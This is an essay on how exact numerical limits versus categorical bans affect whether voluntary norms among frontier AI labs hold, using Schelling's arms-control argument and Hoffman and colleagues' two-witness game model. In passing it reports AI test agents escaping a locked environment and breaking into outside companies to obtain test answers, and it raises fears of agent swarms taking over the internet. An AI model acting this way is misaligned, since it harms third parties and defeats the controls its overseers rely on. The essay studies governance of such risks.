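# How precisely defined boundaries affect whether voluntary norms among AI developers hold

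## Voluntary limits in AI development, and what it means to cross one

The companies that build the most capable AI models have made voluntary promises, such as to test a model before release, to hold back one that proves dangerous, and, since the autumn of 2026, to slow parts of their own research. Such restraint becomes a voluntary norm when people across the industry come to expect it of one another. No law enforces these norms, which last because of what others will think or do if someone breaks them. Some set an exact limit, such as a number of days, while others leave the limit to judgement. It is an open question whether the exact ones last longer, and what happens to them when a company comes right up to the limit or goes slightly past it.

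### The developers and their race

Frontier developers, or frontier labs, are the few companies whose models are at or near the limit of what AI can do. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

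With leads that short, a lab that slows down alone could lose its place. Imagine two labs, each of which can race or slow down. Both would rather see everyone slow down than everyone race. But each would most like to race while the other slows, and least like to slow while the other races. Racing is then the better choice for each lab whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that both slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that a lone pause would change who leads the race and accomplish little else, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,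 reasons the same way about countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether this trap is so hard to escape, given that four of the people who supposedly cannot help racing say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. The trap depends on how the labs rank the outcomes. If a lab's leaders would rather have everyone slow down than win, they have reason to slow down whenever they are confident that the others will too. The remaining difficulty is establishing that confidence, which a norm could help with.

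### What keeps a voluntary norm in force

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents it, compliance depends on two beliefs about other people: that they follow the rule, and that they think one ought to follow it. Someone who loses either belief may stop complying without changing their mind about the rule itself.

In the AI industry the pressure to comply comes from several directions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how it works through recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, the other companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. (This is a chief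 executive's account of the company's own strategy, and Amodei has every reason to think it works.)

Employees can also leave and say why. On September 8, 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced a resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, but believed the company was trying its best. Rivals can also match a good practice. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Finally, companies face the possibility of law, which even the "morally binding" White House accord of September 2026 hints at, as Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's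 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

AI companies cannot easily turn a norm into a contract. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why. American antitrust law prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification for it. A joint pause looks much like such a deal. A lab that pauses on its own judgement, under public pressure, runs little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing. But a plaintiff would cite the same features that would make a joint pause hold (firm commitments, a duty to notify, verification, consequences for defectors) as proof of an agreement. For now, the safest legal course is for each company to make its promise alone while watching what the others do.

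Voluntary norms also can't rely on companies' good will when it conflicts with their financial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei argued for slowing down while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complains that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

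Secrecy is the most awkward problem for voluntary limits. Favaro and Clark observe that training runs, the long computations that produce a model, are far easier to hide than missile silos. A developer that secretly continues while the others pause could take the lead, and employees, customers and rivals cannot blame it for a breach they cannot see.

### From the pledges of 2023 to the calls for a slowdown

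In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on threats to human survival, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be sure the others would follow. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, so nobody could say what the extra time was for. Both may be right. That year, developers also made voluntary safety pledges to the White House and published the first frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which safeguards a developer will apply when a model reaches a specified level of danger.

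On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to explicitly ask for a worldwide means of pausing AI development, according to Axios. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", which means defining where the boundary lies and who decides whether it has been crossed.

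On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the frontier companies, followed a week later. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on July 28, when it had 1,134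 names, and counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, so their statement set no limit that anyone could break. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them and found that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want one yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. An old survey of landlords shows why common knowledge might be useful. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. People who misjudge each other in this way can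 keep up a practice that none of them wants, and a public list of names can help correct the mistake.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*), which amounts to hoping for a norm first and an exact line later.

Amodei's essay followed on Saturday, September 12, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more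 capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that training would continue, but companies would take "adequate time" to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan had three steps. The first was to have evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic adopted immediately and on its own. The second was to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries. The third was to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown of its own.

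### Thresholds and categories

Limits in AI differ widely in whether they specify a figure. Amodei's September essay, for example, did not say how long is adequate. A threshold norm sets its limit at a threshold, the point on a scale at which conduct passes from allowed to not allowed. The clearest AI example dates from November 2026, when Anthropic committed not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the wording of the commitment. The model does not change between the fourteenth day and the fifteenth, and a limit of 13 or 20 days would also have made sense.

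A categorical norm draws its line at a difference in kind, as does a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons or letting customers do so. Amodei thought a ban of this sort was the most feasible agreement for the world's governments, and that a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be much harder. But the September essay also cited Cold War treaties that set a threshold by capping the number of missiles.

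A limit's precision does not depend only on whether it is a threshold or a category. The phrase "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" in Amodei's plan refers to a scale but marks no point on it. A ban on helping with biological weapons names a category, but a developer still has to decide which questions about a virus count as help.

Proposed thresholds for AI often concern compute, the processing done by AI chips. People measure it in operations for a single training run and in chip-hours for everything a company does. Ten thousand chips running for a day, for example, use 240,000 chip-hours. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI systems ever build their successors unaided, the pace of progress will depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods, which makes compute an obvious thing to limit.

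A limit on compute usually has to say what the compute is for. The key term here is capabilities research, meaning work whose effect is to make AI models more capable, as opposed to work on safety or on serving customers. These categories can overlap. For example, Favaro and Clark describe a safety project that tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success by how close the stronger model came to the performance it would reach with correct answers, and a method that did well on that measure might easily help to build a better product. Anthropic's 14-day undertaking covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so it depends on the purpose of the research, which an outsider would find harder to check than its effect.

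### Near misses and erosion

The phrase "near miss" covers very different kinds of events. One kind is conduct that stays just within a limit and so doesn't violate it. For example, a driver might go 64 mph where the limit is 65, or a developer that has promised to use at most half of its compute for capabilities research might use 49.9%. People may see this as good discipline or as gaming the limit, depending on what they think the limit is for.

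A slight or accidental breach still crosses the line, as when the driver drifts up to 67 on a downhill stretch. In AI, developers expect one another to keep agents they are testing from attacking outside systems. Amodei concedes that incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a developer has crossed a line. OpenAI has promised to halt development if a model reaches "critical", the top tier of risk in its safety policy, until its controls improve. Nolan reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have reached that tier, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. The company paused some of its work, but without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge or just being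 careful.

Any of these events might leave a norm as strong as before or begin to erode it. Erosion is the gradual loss of a norm's hold, and its signs are more breaches, weaker reactions to them, or a line that somebody quietly moves. A count of breaches alone can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who hunted alone during a famine so that they would not have to share what they caught. The trouble they took to avoid sharing shows that the norm still had a hold on them, even though a count of shared meals would have suggested it was dead. By the same reasoning, a developer that conceals a breach still fears what others will think, while one that mentions it in passing, to general indifference, probably does not. A company that raises its own threshold openly and gives reasons invites debate about the change, unlike one that changes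 the number in a new version of its policy without announcing it. Erosion may also come with little warning, since established patterns of behaviour often collapse abruptly.

People who have thought about voluntary limits disagree about how precision affects them. Some think a norm lasts only if it follows a difference in kind that people already recognise, so a number picked from a scale will eventually fail. Others think a number can last as well as any category if the parties have agreed on it and each expects the others to keep to it. Still others think precision matters less than it appears to, or does harm because an exact limit shows everyone how far they can go.

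## The view that norms hold only at differences in kind

The idea that restraint holds best at a difference in kind comes mostly from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how enemies bargain without talking. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked why the armies of Europe never used poison gas on each other in the Second World War. Their governments had signed a protocol against gas in 1925, but only the fear that the other side would retaliate with gas held them to it. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints the argument at length.

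The armies could have settled on many other rules, such as using gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Schelling thought that some of these might have made sense, and that many might have favoured neither side. But armies at war could not negotiate over which to adopt. Each had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong first guess might have ruined the chance of any limit. Both sides could arrive at "no gas" without communicating because, unlike "some gas", it didn't require them to settle how much, where and under what circumstances.

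Schelling thought the same of nuclear weapons. "There is a simplicity, a kind of virginity, about all-or-none distinctions," he wrote, which differences of degree lack. If an army may use ten weapons, it is hard to explain why it may not use eleven, or twenty. If it may use them only on troops in the field, someone must still decide how close to a village one can fall. Once a general has dropped one on a uniquely important bridge, a second target will look almost as compelling, and then a third.

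Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, rejected the idea that the nuclear line holds because nuclear weapons do so much more damage than others. By about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought the taboo should not cover the small ones, but it still did. In the 1970s Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss, without argument, a proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. The damage from a small explosion in a cavern can hardly explain that reaction. They treated nuclear explosions as different in kind, whatever their size or purpose, and wanted to keep it that way.

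Respecting a line of this kind can look absurd in practice. During the Korean War, the United States never bombed air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombers flew from North Korea. Planes that had started in Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on a North Korean airstrip on the way to their American targets. The touchdown had no military value, but it kept the planes just inside the line, which continued to hold.

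Schelling's argument applies to bargaining without words, which leaves "little room for fine print". With enough time and lawyers, two sides could have negotiated a line across Korea almost anywhere. AI developers can communicate openly too, since any of them can publish a numerical limit. That would be enough if the only difficulty were guessing which limit the others had in mind, so the case against numerical limits needs a further argument about what happens once everyone knows the limit.

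### A game between two witnesses

Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) make that argument with a mathematical model in *Why norms are categorical*. Game theorists had long known that a group can sustain almost any norm if its members punish both violators and those who fail to punish them. But this doesn't explain why so many norms follow categories, even where people care about something that varies by degree. For example, the American government did little while Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, killed roughly 100,000 civilians, and then considered going to war when he used chemical weapons.

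In the model, someone commits an offence whose harm is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale. Two witnesses each estimate the harm, with an error of up to ε in either direction, and then decide whether to sanction the offender without consulting each other. Each witness's gain or loss depends only on what the two of them do. The letters stand for the four possible results for one witness, and the numbers are the paper's example.

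| | The other witness sanctions | The other witness holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanction** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **Hold back** | c = 2 | d = 4 |

Each witness does best by matching the other, because a is larger than c and d is larger than b. The worst result for a witness is to sanction alone, as when one government cuts off trade with a dictator and loses the business without changing anything.

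How confident must a witness be before sanctioning? If the other witness sanctions with probability x, then sanctioning is worth ax + b(1 − x) on average, and holding back is worth cx + d(1 − x). The two are equal when x reaches

p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

In the example, p is 4/6, or 0.67, so a witness wants to sanction only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the other witness will too. The riskier it is to act alone, the higher p is.

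Now suppose the witnesses adopt a threshold norm: each should sanction whenever the estimated harm is above a certain line. Consider a witness whose estimate falls exactly on it. The true harm is as likely to be a little more as a little less, and the other witness makes an independent error, so the other estimate has an even chance of being above the line. Sanctioning is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 and holding back is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the witness prefers to hold back. The same goes for an estimate slightly above the line, where the other witness is only slightly more likely than not to sanction, so the norm there requires a sanction that neither witness wants to impose.

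### How the line gives way

Leniency spreads beyond a small zone above the line because each witness can foresee the other's leniency, and that moves the line again.

Suppose AI developers have promised to use at most 50% of their compute for capabilities research, and two observers with the payoffs in the table can each estimate a company's share to within five percentage points. An observer who needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will also impose sanctions will act only on an estimate of about 51.8% or more. Both observers can work this out. But if each expects the other to act only above 51.8%, an estimate of 51.8% gives no better than even odds of joint action, so each waits for about 53.7%. Each round of this reasoning raises the threshold by another 1.8 points, until it reaches the top of the scale and nobody sanctions any share.

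Better measurement slows this process, but the norm would hold only if there were no error at all. With these payoffs, each step is about 0.37 times the largest possible error, so if observers were accurate to within one point, the line would move about 0.37 points a round and still end up in the same place.

Real people may not follow a chain of reasoning through dozens of steps, so Hoffman and colleagues also ran computer simulations in which nobody reasons. Each member of a population followed one of ten strategies, from always sanctioning to never sanctioning, with thresholds in between. In every round, the strategies that earned more became more common, and each member had a 5% chance of switching to a random strategy. Everyone started at the same threshold. With p at two-thirds, people with a slightly higher threshold than average kept doing slightly better, so the average gradually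 rose until everyone had stopped sanctioning. The average across 500 runs showed the same pattern.

When p is below one-half, the threshold drifts down instead. Sanctioning alone is then less risky than staying silent while others sanction. A witness whose estimate falls just below the threshold therefore sanctions to be safe, which lowers the threshold further, and eventually everyone sanctions everything. This destroys the norm just as silence does, because a developer that faces condemnation whatever it does has no reason to stay within the limit. The threshold stays put only if p is exactly one-half, which would be a coincidence.

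This problem differs from Schelling's because both witnesses know exactly where the line is, and each knows that the other knows. They are unsure how the other has read this particular case. A slight breach therefore weakens the norm by going unpunished, but the norm can also erode before anyone breaks it, if each witness comes to doubt that the other would act on a close call.

### Why a category survives

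Under a categorical norm, each witness gets a yes or a no instead of an estimate. In the paper's example, inspectors from two countries look for traces of chemical weapons. The weapons were in use in 20% of cases, and each inspector is wrong 5% of the time.

Out of 1,000 cases, 200 involve chemical weapons. One inspector correctly finds traces in 190 of those and wrongly finds them in 40 of the other 800, for a total of 230 positive findings. The second inspector will also report traces in about 182 of the 230, or 79%. That is above the 67% that a witness needs under the payoffs in the table, so a country whose inspector finds traces will want to impose sanctions. If its inspector finds no traces, there is only a 6% chance that the other inspector found them, so the country will want to hold back, and the norm is self-enforcing despite the inspectors' mistakes.

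The norm survives because no finding can be close to the line. A witness's confidence that the other will act jumps from 6% to 79%, and p lies in that gap. On a continuous scale, confidence rises smoothly through 50%, so there is no gap. Hoffman and colleagues prove more generally that the norm holds only if the jump at the line straddles p.

However, a difference in kind supports a norm only when witnesses can recognise it reliably and breaches are common enough that most positive findings are correct. If each inspector's error rate were 10% instead of 5%, a witness who found traces would, by the same calculation, be only 65% confident that the other had found them too, which is just too low for the payoffs in the example. If the error rate stayed at 5% but only one case in twenty involved chemical weapons, half of all positive findings would be false alarms. A witness who found traces would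 then be only 50% confident that the other had too, no more than a witness whose reading falls exactly on a numerical threshold. A ban on AI assistance with biological weapons may fail both conditions if people often disagree about what counts as assistance and real breaches are few.

### Coarse scales and other exceptions

Many real scales have a limited number of levels. Suppose harm has ten equally likely levels, two witnesses can each be wrong by at most one level, and they should sanction at level 5 or above. A witness who observes a 5 knows that the true level is 4, 5 or 6, so the probability that the other witness has observed at least a 5 is two-thirds. For a witness who observes a 4, that probability is one-third. The norm can therefore hold for any p between 0.33 and 0.67. With 20 levels and errors of up to two, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. With 100 levels and errors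 of up to ten, it is only 0.48 to 0.52.

Whether a threshold holds therefore depends on how many levels an error can span. In the simulations with ten levels, a threshold stayed in place when p was 0.67, at the edge of the permitted range, and collapsed when p was 0.8. This is mildly encouraging for frontier safety frameworks, which often sort models into a handful of risk tiers. A promise tied to a tier might hold if outsiders rarely misjudged a model by more than one tier. But agreeing to record a continuous measure only as "over" or "under" does not give the same benefit, because each witness still knows privately that the estimate was close and will still hesitate.

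The argument also depends on witnesses being unable to share what they know or commit in advance to act on their estimates. If they observe the harm without error, each knows exactly what the others have seen, and a norm can hold at any line. The same is true if there is a single reading that everyone can see. Witnesses who can commit in advance have no reason to worry about whether the others will act.

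The problem also doesn't arise for people who can act alone. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to take an offender as a partner. If larger offences are a sign of worse character, this person can refuse anyone whose offence exceeds a certain level, regardless of what others do. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency can sue companies whose pollution exceeds a set level without waiting for others to support it.

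In a mixed case, witnesses want to act together but also gain more from punishing a worse offence. Then p falls as the harm rises, and if the effect is strong enough, one threshold becomes possible, where p equals one-half. The group could not maintain a threshold anywhere else, even if a different one would prevent more harm. At most one threshold is also possible when moderate offences are more common than extreme ones, and in the simulations the group's threshold drifted away from that point even when everyone started there.

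Adding witnesses does not help. A witness whose estimate is exactly on the line should consider every number of others joining in, from none to all, equally likely, so the norm holds only if the payoffs happen to balance. If sanctions can vary in size, two witnesses who want to match each other's severity still cannot sustain a sudden jump at a line, but they can sustain a response that grows steadily with the offence. Developers' critics might therefore be able to sustain a norm of proportionate criticism without a threshold.

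### Strict rules without natural categories

People also value strict rules for a reason unrelated to differences in kind. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, build a model in which everyone can see whether a person has done their share, but nobody can be sure why someone hasn't. Two flatmates might agree to clean whenever each thinks it is their turn. This reasonably excuses anyone who is ill or overworked, but it also lets a lazy flatmate pretend to be overworked. If one agrees to clean on Sundays and the other on Thursdays, missing a day breaks the agreement whatever the reason.

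In the model, whether people do their share depends on their patience, the weight they give to future benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose doing one's share lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and keeping the next person's trust raises it by 2. Under a rule with no exceptions, anyone with a patience of at least 0.25 does their share in normal times. If the rule allows for hardship, and false excuses succeed 40% of the time, the necessary patience rises to 0.42. People between these two thresholds are opportunists, who do their share only when the rule leaves them no excuse. The strict rule sometimes makes people contribute when they shouldn't have to, but Lie-Panis and colleagues expect groups to accept that drawback where trust is low.

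One of their examples of a strict rule is the speed limit, which binds drivers even on an empty road in perfect conditions but is a number on a continuous scale. Schelling's doubts about "some gas" combined two problems. The first, "How much?", is a question of degree, which the witnesses in Hoffman's model struggle with. The second, "Under what circumstances?", invites excuses, and a number can rule those out just as well as a category can. If capabilities research were capped at 50% with no exceptions, observers would still argue about 51%, but a developer could not claim that it needed 70% because a competitor was catching up.

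### Experiments on how people punish

A simpler explanation than Hoffman's is that categories are easier to notice, describe and remember. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some part, but doubt that it explains cases in which the stakes were high and people thought hard, such as the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, when President Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons. Unlike the simpler explanation, their theory also predicts that people will pay more attention to categories when enforcing a norm together than when deciding something for themselves.

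*The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, the later version of the work, by Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, adds two experiments on people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In one, 501 participants each read one version of each of five short stories. The versions differed in the number of peaceful protest leaders executed by a foreign government's state police (one to ten), the population of an invaded island (1,000 to 10,000), the price of a shoplifted item ($2 to $20), the years that a man left to die on a railway track would otherwise have lived, and the hours a volunteer gave to a soup kitchen. For every story, some participants read a version with no offence (or, for the soup kitchen, no good deed).

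Participants responded strongly to whether an offence had occurred, but its size made almost no difference. The first execution had an estimated effect of 1.30 on their judgments of how far the government had violated human rights, and each further execution had an effect of 0.00. Participants also thought that other countries' sanctions would make future killings less likely, but the number already dead did not change the size of the effect they expected. The invaded island was a partial exception. Support for defending it rose by 1.06 with the smallest invasion and by another 0.04 for each additional thousand inhabitants, which over the whole range adds up to about a third of the initial increase.

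These answers fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Someone who reads only about six executions has no other number to compare them with, and may rate the story simply as an atrocity. More importantly, although some stories described no offence and others described offences of various sizes, none contained a numerical limit. The answers therefore cannot show whether people would treat six deaths differently from four if governments had agreed to act at five.

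In the other experiment, 578 participants played for small sums of money. One player, called the Roller, chose between a fair die and one that favoured the Roller, and the Roller's partner stood to lose either 25 or 50 cents. Some participants were bystanders who learned of this and could spend up to 15 cents to take up to 45 cents from the Roller. The rest were the Roller's partners and could pay up to 30 cents to leave the game. Yoeli and colleagues expected the size of the possible loss to matter more to the partners, who were protecting themselves, than to the bystanders, who were punishing, and it did (an effect of 0.35, p = .025). Participants in both roles were willing to pay more when the Roller chose the unfair die, so the bystanders did respond to the Roller's choice.

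This result has a more ordinary explanation, however. Those who paid to leave were protecting their own money, while the punishers were reacting to a stranger's loss, and it would be odd if both groups cared equally about the amount. The experiment also does not reproduce the mechanism in the model, because each punisher acted alone and did not have to guess what a second punisher would do. Hoffman and colleagues would answer that people carry over habits learned in situations where they do need others to join them. That may be true, but an experiment with two punishers, noisy estimates and a published threshold would have tested the theory more directly.

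### Who would enforce a limit on AI

In the AI industry, the witnesses are anyone who might notice that a developer has crossed a limit and could sanction it. They include its employees and customers, outside evaluators, journalists, governments and other developers. A sanction might be a resignation, a cancelled contract, a public accusation or another developer's decision to abandon its own restraint. The model's relevance depends on whether these witnesses need others to join them in imposing sanctions.

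This view probably fits employees best. A researcher who resigns alone in protest gives up a valuable job and may change nothing (the worst cell of the table), whereas several hundred who threaten to leave together could force a company to back down. Suppose the company has promised to stay under 50%, and a researcher calculates from internal records that the true share is 52%. Colleagues may have counted a borderline project differently and arrived at 49%, so the researcher has good reason to wait, as do the colleagues who also arrived at 52%. If the company had instead promised to do no capabilities research with a certain model, and then plainly did some, everyone who noticed could be fairly sure that others would see it the same way.

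Developers who watch one another also have to guess how much compute the others use, though each knows its own use. Hoffman and colleagues discuss a close parallel in colluding firms. Producers can more easily keep to a rule such as selling only through De Beers, the diamond company, than to one such as pricing at least 20% above cost, because no producer can see another's costs precisely. This fits Amodei's view that a ban on AI-made biological weapons is more feasible than a speed limit.

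The model makes things look too easy in one respect, because it draws the size of each offence at random and most cases therefore fall well clear of the line. A real developer can choose how close to the line it operates. If it uses 49.9% of its compute under a cap of 50%, nearly every outside estimate will fall close to the cap. If observers can be wrong by up to five points, almost half of them will wrongly see a breach. By the time the company does go slightly over the limit, observers will be used to ignoring readings of 51% or 52%.

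Rival companies fit the model much less well. A rival that responds to a breach by speeding up its own research may benefit whether or not anyone else joins in, and in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios applied to the labs, it would prefer to race anyway. Like someone choosing a partner, it can act on any threshold it likes. The danger is that rivals will punish too readily. A lab that wants a reason to race might treat an estimate of 50.5% as a breach, while one that benefits from the slowdown might overlook 60%, so the limit in practice would depend on the rival's interests instead of the published figure. Labs whose leaders would rather see everyone slow down than win fit the model better, because they would want to resume racing only if they expected others to do the same.

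The ability to act alone may also explain how the Cold War treaties that Amodei cites could set numerical limits on missiles. If one superpower broke a limit, the other could build more missiles without waiting for a third country to agree. Customers who worry about a model's safety can likewise switch developers alone, though most know far less about a developer's compute than the superpowers knew about each other's missiles.

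The antitrust law that Felstead describes makes two of the model's solutions, sharing information and committing in advance to punish, risky for developers to arrange among themselves. Employees, evaluators and customers do not compete in the market for AI models, so they may be freer than the companies to coordinate a response.

A single limit can combine a number with a difference in kind, as Anthropic's 14-day promise does. For those 14 days the rule is "no capabilities research", which resembles "no gas". If an employee sees the model doing such research on the third day, it doesn't matter whether colleagues would call it the second day or the fourth, because all three days fall within the limit. The date is in doubt only around the fourteenth day, but on any day a colleague could look at the same experiment and believe it was aimed at safety.

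## The view that a number fixed by agreement can hold

A speed limit of 65 mph would work about as well at 64 or 66. Nothing special happens to a car at 65, but drivers and police all know the limit. Some people conclude that a limit on AI doesn't have to mark a difference in kind either.

### The dispute over red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog. The organisers' examples included bans on mass surveillance, AI that copies itself without permission and AI that passes itself off as human.

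On the internet forum LessWrong, a critic replied that almost none of these lines was clear. People already use AI for mass surveillance, and many systems already impersonate humans. Models keep improving on tests of self-replication, and no score stands out as the place to stop. The critic wanted what game theorists call a focal point, an option that people converge on without discussion because each expects the others to pick it. To show how little the list ruled out, the critic made up three more "red lines", against AI that takes many people's jobs, spreads inaccurate information or uses water that nearby communities need. In the critic's view, a real red line has an identifiable trigger and a drastic response to anyone crossing it.

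Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the people behind the call, accepted that there was a grey area but thought people could draw a line through it anyway. Segerie argued that aviation and nuclear power work with a figure such as a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. That figure could have been ten times higher or lower, in Segerie's view, because the important thing is to have a threshold. Segerie thought people should create a focal point for AI if none exists. The treaty could leave the exact definitions to a technical body, which would update them as the science improved.

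Segerie's figure is rough. Nuclear regulators often use one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a target for severe damage to the core, while aircraft designers aim for less than one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure that could destroy the plane. If anything, this helps the argument, since the two industries chose very different numbers and both worked. But both industries have regulators who can refuse a licence or ground a plane on their own. These cases show that an arbitrary number can hold when one body judges and enforces it, which is easier than getting employees, customers and rival companies to uphold it together.

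Segerie also pointed to thresholds a developer had already written down. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, a model is "critical" for self-improvement if it makes a model generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in about four weeks) and could sustain that pace for several months. A quarter or a tenth would have been just as reasonable. The definition is far more exact than "no self-improvement", but it leaves OpenAI to work out how much of a speed-up is due to the model.

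Agreeing on such a number may be harder than keeping to it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines. Participants noted that AI already helps to train and improve other AI, and that self-improvement is continuous, so any limit would be politically and technically contentious. Each company has a reason to want the threshold slightly above its own current level. Even after companies agree on a threshold, one that asks to raise it from 50% to 55% can fairly say that there was never anything special about 50%. Segerie's technical body could update the threshold for good reasons, but it would also be an obvious target for lobbying.

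### Numbers in arms control

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a related argument from law. Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that a rule defined by the worst outcome can't be triggered until that outcome has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. The lawyer argues that negotiators of nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned measurable steps toward disaster. The examples are nuclear tests with any yield above zero, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km.

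All of these figures are real, but most of them are not treaty bans. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 does ban every nuclear explosion, but nearly thirty years later it had still not come into force. Its limit of zero is also the kind of all-or-none line that Schelling recommended, so it is poor evidence that numbers picked from a scale can hold.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, estimates that 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, might be enough for one bomb. The agency plans its inspections around these figures. They do not mark a boundary between allowed and forbidden conduct, because a country that diverts 7 kg of plutonium to a weapon has still broken its agreement.

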